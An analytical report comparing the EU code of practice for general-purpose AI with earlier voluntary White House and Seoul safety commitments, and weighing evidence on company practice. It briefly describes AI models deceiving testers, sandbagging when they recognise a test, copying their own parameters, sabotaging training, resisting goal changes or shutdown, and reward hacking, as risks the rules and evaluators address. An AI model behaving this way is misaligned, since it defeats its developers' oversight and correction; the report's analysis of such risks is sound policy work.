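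- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The companies that made the White House promises had already agreed to test for weapons and hacking risks, so the code roughly matches the promises on those two risks. Their only promise related to loss of control covered models that copy themselves. The code's definition also includes deception, resistance to goal changes, power-seeking, and models that build or improve other models. Neither the Seoul nor the White House text mentions manipulation.

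A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. It starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also draws on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, damage to the environment and concentration of power. It then keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition, which requires them to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. That requirement will probably exclude many risks, such as discrimination, which is also a familiar fault of much simpler software.

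*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise between drafting participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The four fixed risks mostly reflect the first view, and fundamental rights appear only under manipulation.

### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the decision to stop

The code adopted Seoul's thresholds as its risk tiers with few changes. Each tier must describe a measurable level of model capability. For each risk, at least one tier must lie above what the model can already do, so that the company has decided in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. The Seoul companies had also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they could define thresholds by estimated risk or the strength of safeguards instead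 of capability. Still, a company with clear capability thresholds in its Seoul framework would have little to rewrite.

The code's safety margin is new. Suppose a company sets a tier at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its model scores 55%. The testers may have missed the best way of prompting the model, a later update may improve it, or users may find a way round its safeguards. If the company allows a margin of ten percentage points for these uncertainties, it must treat the model as having reached the tier. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to take such uncertainties into account, but lets the company decide how large it is.

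The most consequential question in all three texts is what happens when a risk is too high, and here the code is closest to the Seoul text. In that text, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK government featured this pledge prominently in its announcement and stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined it. Measure 4.2 of the code allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

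Measure 4.2 adds some detail to the Seoul promises. It also applies when a company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and it lists possible responses, such as restricting the model's release or recalling it. After adding safeguards, the company must assess the risks again before it continues. But the company sets the limit and judges whether the model has crossed it, as it did under the Seoul promises. This measure is the best evidence in the text for supporters of the claim, because a duty to hold back a finished product could cost a developer more than all the paperwork combined, and 16 companies had already accepted that duty in principle.

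The safeguards in Commitment 5 also match the Seoul promises fairly well. The companies at Seoul promised to explain how they would choose and apply safeguards, such as changes to a model's behaviour. The code adds that safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. It suggests filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, or giving access to vetted users first, but none of these methods is compulsory.

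### Modelling and estimating risk

The methods a signatory must use to reach its decision are much less familiar. For every systemic risk, it has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen. Measure 3.3 then requires it to model the risk by tracing the path from the AI model to the harm. For example, a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a power grid might break down into finding a weakness, writing the code to exploit it, getting inside the network and staying there unnoticed. The signatory would work out at which steps the AI model makes a difference. Test results fit into this analysis because each test can represent a step.

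Under Measure 3.4, the signatory estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express the estimate in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, in a grid with entries like "unlikely" and "high impact", or in a single word such as "moderate".

Neither the Seoul nor the White House promises require any of this. The Seoul companies promised to consider a model's capabilities, its context and the effect of safeguards, but they could do so and judge a model safe without estimating the probability of harm. The code's duty is new, but it is hard to judge how demanding it is, because one company could do months of quantitative work to meet it while another might try to just call the risk "low". The requirement to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods ought to rule out such a bare label wherever better methods exist.

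### Testing and outside evaluators

All three texts require testing, but the White House and Seoul promises contain little about its quality, while the code has an appendix on it. Evaluations must be sound enough for others to reproduce, and must help the company understand how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skills and tools that a realistic attacker would have. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. The evaluation team needs enough time, staff and computing power, as well as relevant expertise, which a doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate.

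Companies have promised some outside testing since 2023. The White House text mentions independent domain experts, and the Seoul text mentions independent third-party evaluators, though only "as appropriate". The code is stricter than both because it requires testing by external evaluators before release, with narrow exceptions. A company that uses an exception must justify it to the AI Office. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the provider and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

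The code gives outside evaluators access that the Seoul and White House promises did not. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must give them free access to its most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, which follows even dangerous instructions. Testing it shows more directly what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, since the ordinary version may simply refuse when asked for help with a weapon.

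The signatory must publish the criteria it uses to select these evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules. It can delay publication of their findings, but normally by no more than a few weeks. A company that signed the White House commitments could have kept its promise to reward people who report flaws without giving anybody this kind of access.

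### Security

The code sets a minimum for the "adequate" cybersecurity that the Act requires, by describing the attackers a company must be able to resist. The outside attackers are roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on a single operation. They have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This description fits a capable criminal group better than a major intelligence service, but a signatory must also plan for any other attackers it expects.

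The insiders are more varied and include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and senior managers. They also include AI models, which might copy their own parameters out of the company or sabotage the training of other models.

The White House companies had promised to limit access to unreleased parameters to people who needed it for their job, to store them securely and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. At Seoul they promised "robust security controls". The code turns these promises into a long list of measures. A company should keep a register of every device that holds the parameters, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and run background checks on people who might gain access. It should also test the integrity of its staff periodically and run models in isolated environments. A company can replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose,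 but it has to explain the replacement to the AI Office. The duty is stricter, mainly because the older promises set no minimum for measuring a company's defences.

### The Model Report and the people responsible

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations, safety evaluations and effects on fairness. At Seoul, companies also promised to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments (the US government for OpenAI and Google), as appropriate.

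Under Commitment 7, signatories send their Model Report to the AI Office in Brussels, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report centres on a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable and a list of conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can form their own impression. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and report technical advances that could change the level of risk. Such information is commercially valuable, and no company had previously promised it to a foreign regulator.

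Signatories also send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework. Commitment 10 requires them to keep further records, such as a detailed description of the model's architecture and their main decisions on risk, and to provide them if the AI Office asks. The Model Report is a stricter form of the older reporting promises, and the duty to keep records for a regulator is new.

Seoul's companies had also promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Commitment 8 of the code is stricter. It divides responsibility into four parts: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is effective. Under the code, a company normally satisfies this duty if a board committee has oversight, the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates, another executive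 who runs neither monitors them, and an internal audit function checks the whole system. Banks have long separated these roles, but an AI start-up whose head of research also makes the final decisions on safety would need to reorganise.

More than a year after the code appeared, the meaning of Commitment 8 was still uncertain enough to need a study, and companies evidently still had reason to wonder whether their organisational structures were adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, addresses how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. The study analyses the wording, context and purpose of the text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with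 priorities and a detailed checklist.

Commitment 8 also requires a healthy "risk culture", which has no equivalent in either promise. Signs of such a culture include staff feeling able to raise concerns and companies not retaliating against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

### Serious incidents

The closest the voluntary texts come to incident reporting is the White House promise to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company could keep this promise by joining an industry forum. Commitment 9 of the code requires signatories to report individual serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, in some cases within days. The report covers who was harmed, the chain of events, the model's role and what the company intends to do, with an analysis of the causes to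 follow.

The company must look for incidents itself, in sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers, and make it easy for customers and others to report them. It must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including any in which a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. This duty to find and report incidents is new, and a company's earlier safety work prepares it less for this duty than for any other, because other people hold much of the information.

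### Where the promises reach further

In the White House commitments, companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images and to provide tools for recognising content from their own systems. The code's safety chapter contains no such requirement and mentions watermarks only as one possible way of tracking how people use a model. However, Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark it.

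None of the code's ten commitments covers research into societal risks. The White House companies promised to give priority to work on bias, discrimination and privacy, and to protect children. A signatory of the code must consider such risks when it looks for systemic ones, but if it decides that they are not systemic, the chapter requires nothing further. The code also omits the promise to use AI against disease and climate change, which a law about safety has little need to include. It keeps rewards for people who find flaws mostly as an example of good monitoring and as a security measure for companies to use where appropriate.

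The loss of public information matters more. The White House companies promised a public report for every significant model within the scope of their commitments, and the Seoul companies promised to publish their frameworks. The code requires a company to publish only summaries, with sensitive passages removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials in Brussels will see far more than before, but journalists and academics might see less than the companies had promised. The Seoul companies also said that trusted outsiders, including home governments as appropriate, should have a say in their thresholds. A signatory of the code only has to describe whether outsiders influence its decisions.

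| Subject | Earlier promise | What the code requires | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | The same, plus forecasts and a record of the company's own breaches | Stricter |
| Weapons and cyber risks | Test for both (White House) | Assess both for every model | Matching |
| Loss of control | Test for self-replication (White House) | Assess a much broader risk | Stricter |
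| Harmful manipulation | None | Assess it for every model | New |
| Risk tiers | Thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul) | Measurable tiers based on capability | Matching |
| Safety margin | None | Allow for errors and later changes | New |
| Stopping when risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy (Seoul) | Do not develop, release or use | Matching |
| Safeguards | Explain and apply them (Seoul) | Apply them and make them hard to break | Matching |
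| Risk modelling and estimates | None | Trace paths to harm; estimate probability and severity | New |
| Quality of testing | Red-teaming (both) | State-of-the-art methods, qualified staff | Stricter |
| External evaluators | Some outside testing (both) | Independent testing as the rule | Stricter |
| Access to versions with the fewest safeguards | None | Free access for external evaluators | New |
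| Security | Protect unreleased parameters (both) | Resist specified attackers and insiders | Stricter |
| Model Report | Public reports; details for trusted actors | Unredacted justification for the AI Office | Stricter |
| Records for a regulator | None | Keep them and hand them over on request | New |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources (Seoul) | Four separate roles, up to board level | Stricter |
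| Risk culture | None | Let staff raise concerns without retaliation | New |
| Serious incidents | Work towards sharing information (White House) | Find, investigate and report each one | New |
| Public reporting | Reports and frameworks (both) | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker |
| Watermarks, research on societal risks | Promised (both) | No equivalent commitment | Absent |

On 18 subjects, the code's duties are at least as strong as the promises. Four match the promises, seven are stricter and seven are new. These counts depend on how one divides the subjects, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the numbers. The code matches the promises on the main decisions, such as setting limits and stopping when a model exceeds them. Most of the additions concern how a company reaches those decisions and how it proves to others that it did so properly.

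### Models used only inside a company

Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Companies can use such models to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. If one escapes control, the harm can begin before any customer has used it. How much the EU rules add to existing promises therefore depends partly on whether they cover internal use.

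The EU duties clearly apply to some extent before release if the company is going to release the model. Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from development, and the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land quoted them, count a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run". Recital 115, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, deals with serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. The dispute is about models that a company uses but never places on the market.

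The case for leaving such models out begins with Article 2. The Act applies to AI systems (models combined with the software and tools that make them usable) when a provider places them on the market or "puts them into service", which can include using them itself. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports leaving them out, because it excludes models used for research and prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

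Pistillo sets out two ways round this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that gives its European staff a model to work with could meet that definition, and the Commission's guidelines include use for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

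Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. Under recital 97, a provider places its own model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface before it can do much useful work in a company, and adding them turns it into a system. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it does not extend to models with systemic risk. The drafters presumably thought the rules would cover internal use of those models without an exception, since they took care to deny them one.

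Relying on a recital weakens this argument, because recitals help courts to interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot override them. The odd result of the narrow reading supports the argument. Under that reading, the Act could apply to a modest AI system used inside a company but would exempt the most capable model used there.

Models developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. Pistillo compares this exemption with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research, done on a small scale under controlled conditions, from research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, a small model that a company trains to study deception would be exempt, but one that it uses to speed up the training of its next commercial model would not. The analogy has limits because some pure science, such as particle physics, is done on an enormous scale.

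Even the broad reading may leave a gap, because much of it depends on use "in the Union" and it is unclear how courts will interpret that phrase. A US company might try to stay outside the rules by keeping a model away from its European offices, although the Act can also apply to AI systems abroad if people in the EU use their output.

The code seems intended to cover internal use of models. Measure 4.2 covers the "use" of a model, which the glossary defines to include use by the signatory itself. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and signatories must consider whether a model could automate AI research. But a full risk assessment and a Model Report are due before a model goes on the market, so a company that never releases a model may never have to produce them. The glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority over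 its own, so the code cannot cover a purely internal model if it is not a general-purpose model under the Act.

The Seoul promises apply whether or not anyone sells the model. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not contain. On the narrow reading of the Act, a company's most advanced internal models therefore fall under its Seoul promise but not its EU duties. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this gap by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Pistillo regards the EU question as still open.

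### When a promise becomes a duty

Only a few of the EU's duties come close to copying the text of earlier promises into law, as the word "codified" suggests. The pledge to stop is the best example, but even there the same wording has different consequences as a duty than as a promise.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company may revise its approach as the science develops, as long as it explains the change publicly. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model above a certain threshold, but its next model exceeds that threshold and a competitor has just released something similar. If the company decides that it set the threshold too low, it can raise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model without breaking its promise.

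A signatory of the code can also revise its tiers, but it must log the change, send the new Framework to the AI Office and justify why the new tiers still keep the risk acceptable. Officials can compare the two versions, ask for test results and conclude that the reasons are inadequate. If the company fails to meet its duties under the Act, the Commission can fine it. The Act therefore does not leave the final decision on a threshold to the company, as the Seoul promises do.

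The standard can also rise without a change to the text. Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting, wrote in the recitals that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out a risk by simpler means. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers accept as best practice. A company that repeats its 2025 tests on a 2027 model could therefore fall short because others have developed better tests, even though repeating them would fulfil a promise to red-team its models.

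Vague wording also costs companies more once a regulator can check compliance, because they need lawyers to tell them what "appropriate" requires. Nobody had to settle what "sufficient resources" meant in the Seoul text, because nobody was in a position to check. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces a scholarly work on such questions. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the announcement that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

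"Codify" also exaggerates how much of the detail is law. The Act contains four brief duties and doesn't mention risk tiers, safety margins or helpful-only versions. Those are in the code, which, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, binds only its signatories. Meta made both the Seoul and White House promises but refused to sign the code. The Commission used to have the power to give a code general validity in the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed it on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) uses a better verb, calling the code the world's first major effort to "translate" high-level ideas about AI safety.

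## Did companies already do what the code asks?

The promises of 2023 and 2024 show what companies said they would do, but supporters of the EU rules also make a claim about what companies actually did. In February 2026 Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told a panel in India that "many companies are already complying with many of the risk mitigation aspects" of the code, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). Like other careful supporters, who tend to qualify the claim, Benifei said "many" of both the companies and the measures. How many that leaves out depends on what counts as existing practice.

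### One company's practice and a typical company's

"Existing practice" can mean that each thing the code asks for is done by at least one company, or that a typical company does all of them. Suppose four developers each use a different one of four safeguards. Every safeguard is then existing practice in the first sense, but a law requiring all four would still make each developer add three.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The researchers also combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 51%. A company that copied its competitors' best text on every criterion would therefore get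 one and a half times the leader's score and almost three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The ceiling there was 75% and the median 20%, so good examples existed but few companies followed them. In risk analysis, the ceiling was only 28% and the median 17%. A supporter could fairly say that the code's governance rules resemble what some companies had already written down, but even that is doubtful for the rules on risk analysis.

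The 51% is a score on SaferAI's criteria, so it doesn't mean that the industry as a whole met half of the code. SaferAI took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and calls them an aspirational benchmark. Stelling and colleagues note that the criteria resemble some of the code's provisions, but leave a proper mapping to future work.

METR's counts from December 2025 support the claim more strongly. All 12 policies assigned responsibility for safety and explained how the company would update the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Nine covered how often to test models, and seven covered how to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Six companies had all six elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The EU's strictest rules almost certainly cover four of these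 companies.

METR recorded whether an element was present. SaferAI also judged how firm and detailed it was, and scored a bare mention at only 10%. Many of the elements were not firm commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say.

### What two SaferAI experts expected the code to change

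Two members of SaferAI compared the code with company practice in the summer of 2025, just after it came out. Both welcomed the code and expected it to change company practice a good deal.

Henry Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, found that the code went beyond companies' current practice in risk coverage, risk estimation, external testing and publication. Anthropic's policy did not cover manipulation and only partly covered cyber offence, while Meta's left out loss of control. Companies compared test results with capability thresholds but did not estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. The rule on external testing addressed an old complaint that companies were "grading their own homework". Even the code's modest requirement to publish summaries went beyond current practice, because several companies had no public framework and many of the documents that companies released with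 their models omitted safety tests.

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, went through the code commitment by commitment in a talk that August and singled out risk estimation (Campos 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). A company might have to state, for example, that with its safeguards in place there was a 1% to 10% chance of somebody using its model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos thought some companies had probably made such estimates privately, but none had published them, for fear of bad publicity.

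The required change in security looked just as large. Campos read the code as requiring companies to withstand every attacker short of a state, including their own employees, and doubted companies would be ready by mid-2026. The commitment on internal responsibility was the most surprising, because few companies had anything like the separate layers of oversight that banks and airlines use.

Campos saw little change in how companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code mostly extended the better companies' existing use of thresholds to the rest, with two exceptions. No company had stated in advance, for all its risks, the test score at which it would stop. And Anthropic's policy allowed it to continue with stopgap safeguards if the proper ones were not ready, which Campos thought the code would rule out. Papadatos gave more weight to the duty to set risk tiers in advance, counting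 it as an improvement in its own right. Still, Campos's judgement fits the comparison of the texts, in which the duties to set tiers and to decide when to stop were among the few that matched the Seoul promises.

Neither expert is neutral. Their organisation, SaferAI, advises companies and governments, co-wrote G42's framework, and works on risk modelling and risk estimation, two of the subjects where its experts saw the most room for improvement. But any bias they have favours the code, and their argument for it is hard to reconcile with the claim that it merely codifies existing practice.

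### Scores for promises and frameworks

The fullest study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. They covered 16 companies, the original seven and the nine that had joined since. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

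The average is a slightly unfair test of the supporters' claim, because the sample includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not on Epoch AI's list of developers above the compute threshold. The six of the 16 companies that are on the list average 66%. The largest developers did better still, with the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

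Companies left much more public evidence of keeping some promises than others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list, and only those two had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies scored worst on protecting model parameters from theft, with 11 scoring zero. The study gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

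A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since most of the promises did not require publication, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scoring also took some judgement, and the two researchers, who scored everything separately, agreed on 76% of the results before they discussed the rest. When a promise was vague, they gave credit for modest steps, so some scores may be too high.

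Companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues named six that had not done so, including Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection, all of which are on Epoch's list. They scored the 12 companies that had published one on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, almost all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

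The SaferAI study acknowledges its limits. It assessed only the companies' written frameworks and could not check whether the processes they described worked. A company with weak practices would therefore score well if its framework was well written, and one with strong practices would score badly if its framework lacked detail. The study also scored G42's framework, which SaferAI had helped to write and which came third.

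SaferAI released an earlier round of ratings in July 2025, a week after the code came out. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic was far from having strong risk management. Companies had barely had time to react to the final code, so this is a fair picture of where they started.

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

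The overall grades are a poor measure of how closely companies' practices matched the code, because they also reflect matters outside it, such as military contracts. The table shows the more relevant grades, those for safety frameworks, beside the other two sets of scores for every developer on Epoch's list that appears in at least one of the studies.

| Developer | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
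|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | None published | Not graded |
| xAI | Made no promise | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Made no promise | None published | D- |
| Mistral | Made no promise | None published | F |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each can be compared. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three. Mistral has the worst documented record, so the rules could require more new work from it than from its American rivals.

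The Future of Life Institute supports strong rules, and its reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. It could not verify what companies reported or judge how much they spent on protecting their models. But the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded in December 2025 that companies' safety practices fell short of emerging standards, including the code. Reviewers said that companies still failed to meet basic requirements such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

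### Late model documentation

Developers usually publish a model card or system card when they release a model, describing the model and the results of safety tests. In 2025 several cards came late. According to Campos, Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and OpenAI's deep research tool was available long before its card. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI released Grok 4 without any card, although the company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

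A late card doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Campos could not tell whether Google had run them late or had been slow to approve the text. Either way, Google did not wait for the finished document before releasing the model. The code normally requires the Model Report before release, so a developer that already runs the tests but writes them up after release would still have to document them earlier.

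xAI's case went further than a missing document. An early draft of its framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version of August 2025 no longer contained those thresholds.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's policy sets security standards that become stricter as models become more capable. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company changed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered some insider threats. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision dated 14 May 2025, and Campos recalled that the change came ten days before the release.

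Anthropic said it had reconsidered the risk and thought protection against outsiders was sufficient at this level. Campos accepted that this might be partly true, but suspected that the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, draws the same conclusion from the timing. Neither had inside evidence. But protecting against insiders is harder, because a company has to assume that any employee might be working for a thief.

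The change matters because Anthropic had been the best example of existing practice on insider threats. Wang and colleagues had found that, of 16 companies, only Anthropic indicated publicly that it had a programme against them, as the companies had promised the White House. Anthropic may have kept the programme after changing its standard. But if the most careful company found full protection against insiders too difficult in May 2025, the code's requirement two months later to plan for them can hardly have described what the industry already did.

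Other companies disclosed less. According to the forum post, OpenAI did not specify which attackers it thought it could resist. Google DeepMind reported reaching the second level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, but Campos equates the code's requirement with the third level.

### How frameworks changed after the code

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute links the revisions to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. On paper, at least, some of the gaps Papadatos had listed were closing.

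Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and models used inside the company. Stelling and colleagues found that only its framework covered all four main risk areas they looked for, which closely match the code's.

Meta's second framework covers loss of control, which its first omitted. In it, Meta commits to publishing a description of how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down. It also commits to giving authorities, where appropriate, summaries of the risks from internal use.

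Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which explains how the company detects serious incidents and reports them under the AI Act and California law. Anthropic's main policy, revised in February 2026, now provides for regular risk reports and for outside experts to review them.

Companies' progress was uneven. OpenAI had signed the code, which requires it to report serious incidents, but it said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. It also disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Its leadership could overrule its safety advisory group. xAI had not defined who makes decisions under its framework. Mistral and Zhipu still had no public framework more than a year after the deadline they had agreed to at Seoul.

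All or nearly all the companies had other gaps in 2025. Few thresholds were numerical. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and when outsiders did test models, the developer sometimes paid them. No company had run a controlled experiment to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. The code does not specifically require such an experiment, but a company without one has less evidence for estimating risk.

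Companies moved away from the code on one important point, the duty to stop when a risk is too high. That duty was the clearest case of the EU writing down a promise companies had already made. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

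Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, turned much of this into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports the company's main argument that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all leading developers do, so one careful company that pauses would fall behind without making the world much safer.

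The argument may be right, but it weakens the claim that the EU asks for little. A signatory of the code must still hold a model back if it finds the risk unacceptable, whatever its competitors are doing. That duty added almost nothing to the pledges companies first made, but several have since loosened their pledges, so the same duty now goes further than their own policies.

### The outside assessors of autumn 2026

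Nearly all the evidence so far comes from documents that companies chose to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors see more of how the companies work.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, had argued for this in September. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Testing the model also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

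Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's plan on 12 September by promising the same employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive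 than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

Two of the assessors have published details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether models do so during tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what it could not see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task properly).

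In one respect, these agreements give outsiders more than the code requires, because the code's rules on external evaluators centre on testing a particular model around its release. They also show that two leading developers can accept closer scrutiny than most companies did in 2025. But they provide no evidence about the other covered developers, and the OpenAI pilot deals only with alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which leaves out much of the code, such as protection against theft and the role of the board. Apollo's and Transluce's projects were too recent to have finished by early December 2026, and for now the agreements are better evidence of how much scrutiny the two companies will permit than of their actual practices.

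### What public documents leave open

Mistral has no public Framework, but outsiders can conclude little from that. It has signed the code, which requires it to send a Framework to the AI Office but not to publish it in full. Mistral may have a thorough Framework that only AI Office officials have read, or it may have none. Outsiders can't be sure about risk estimates either, because signatories may now be giving the AI Office figures that they would never publish in a model card.

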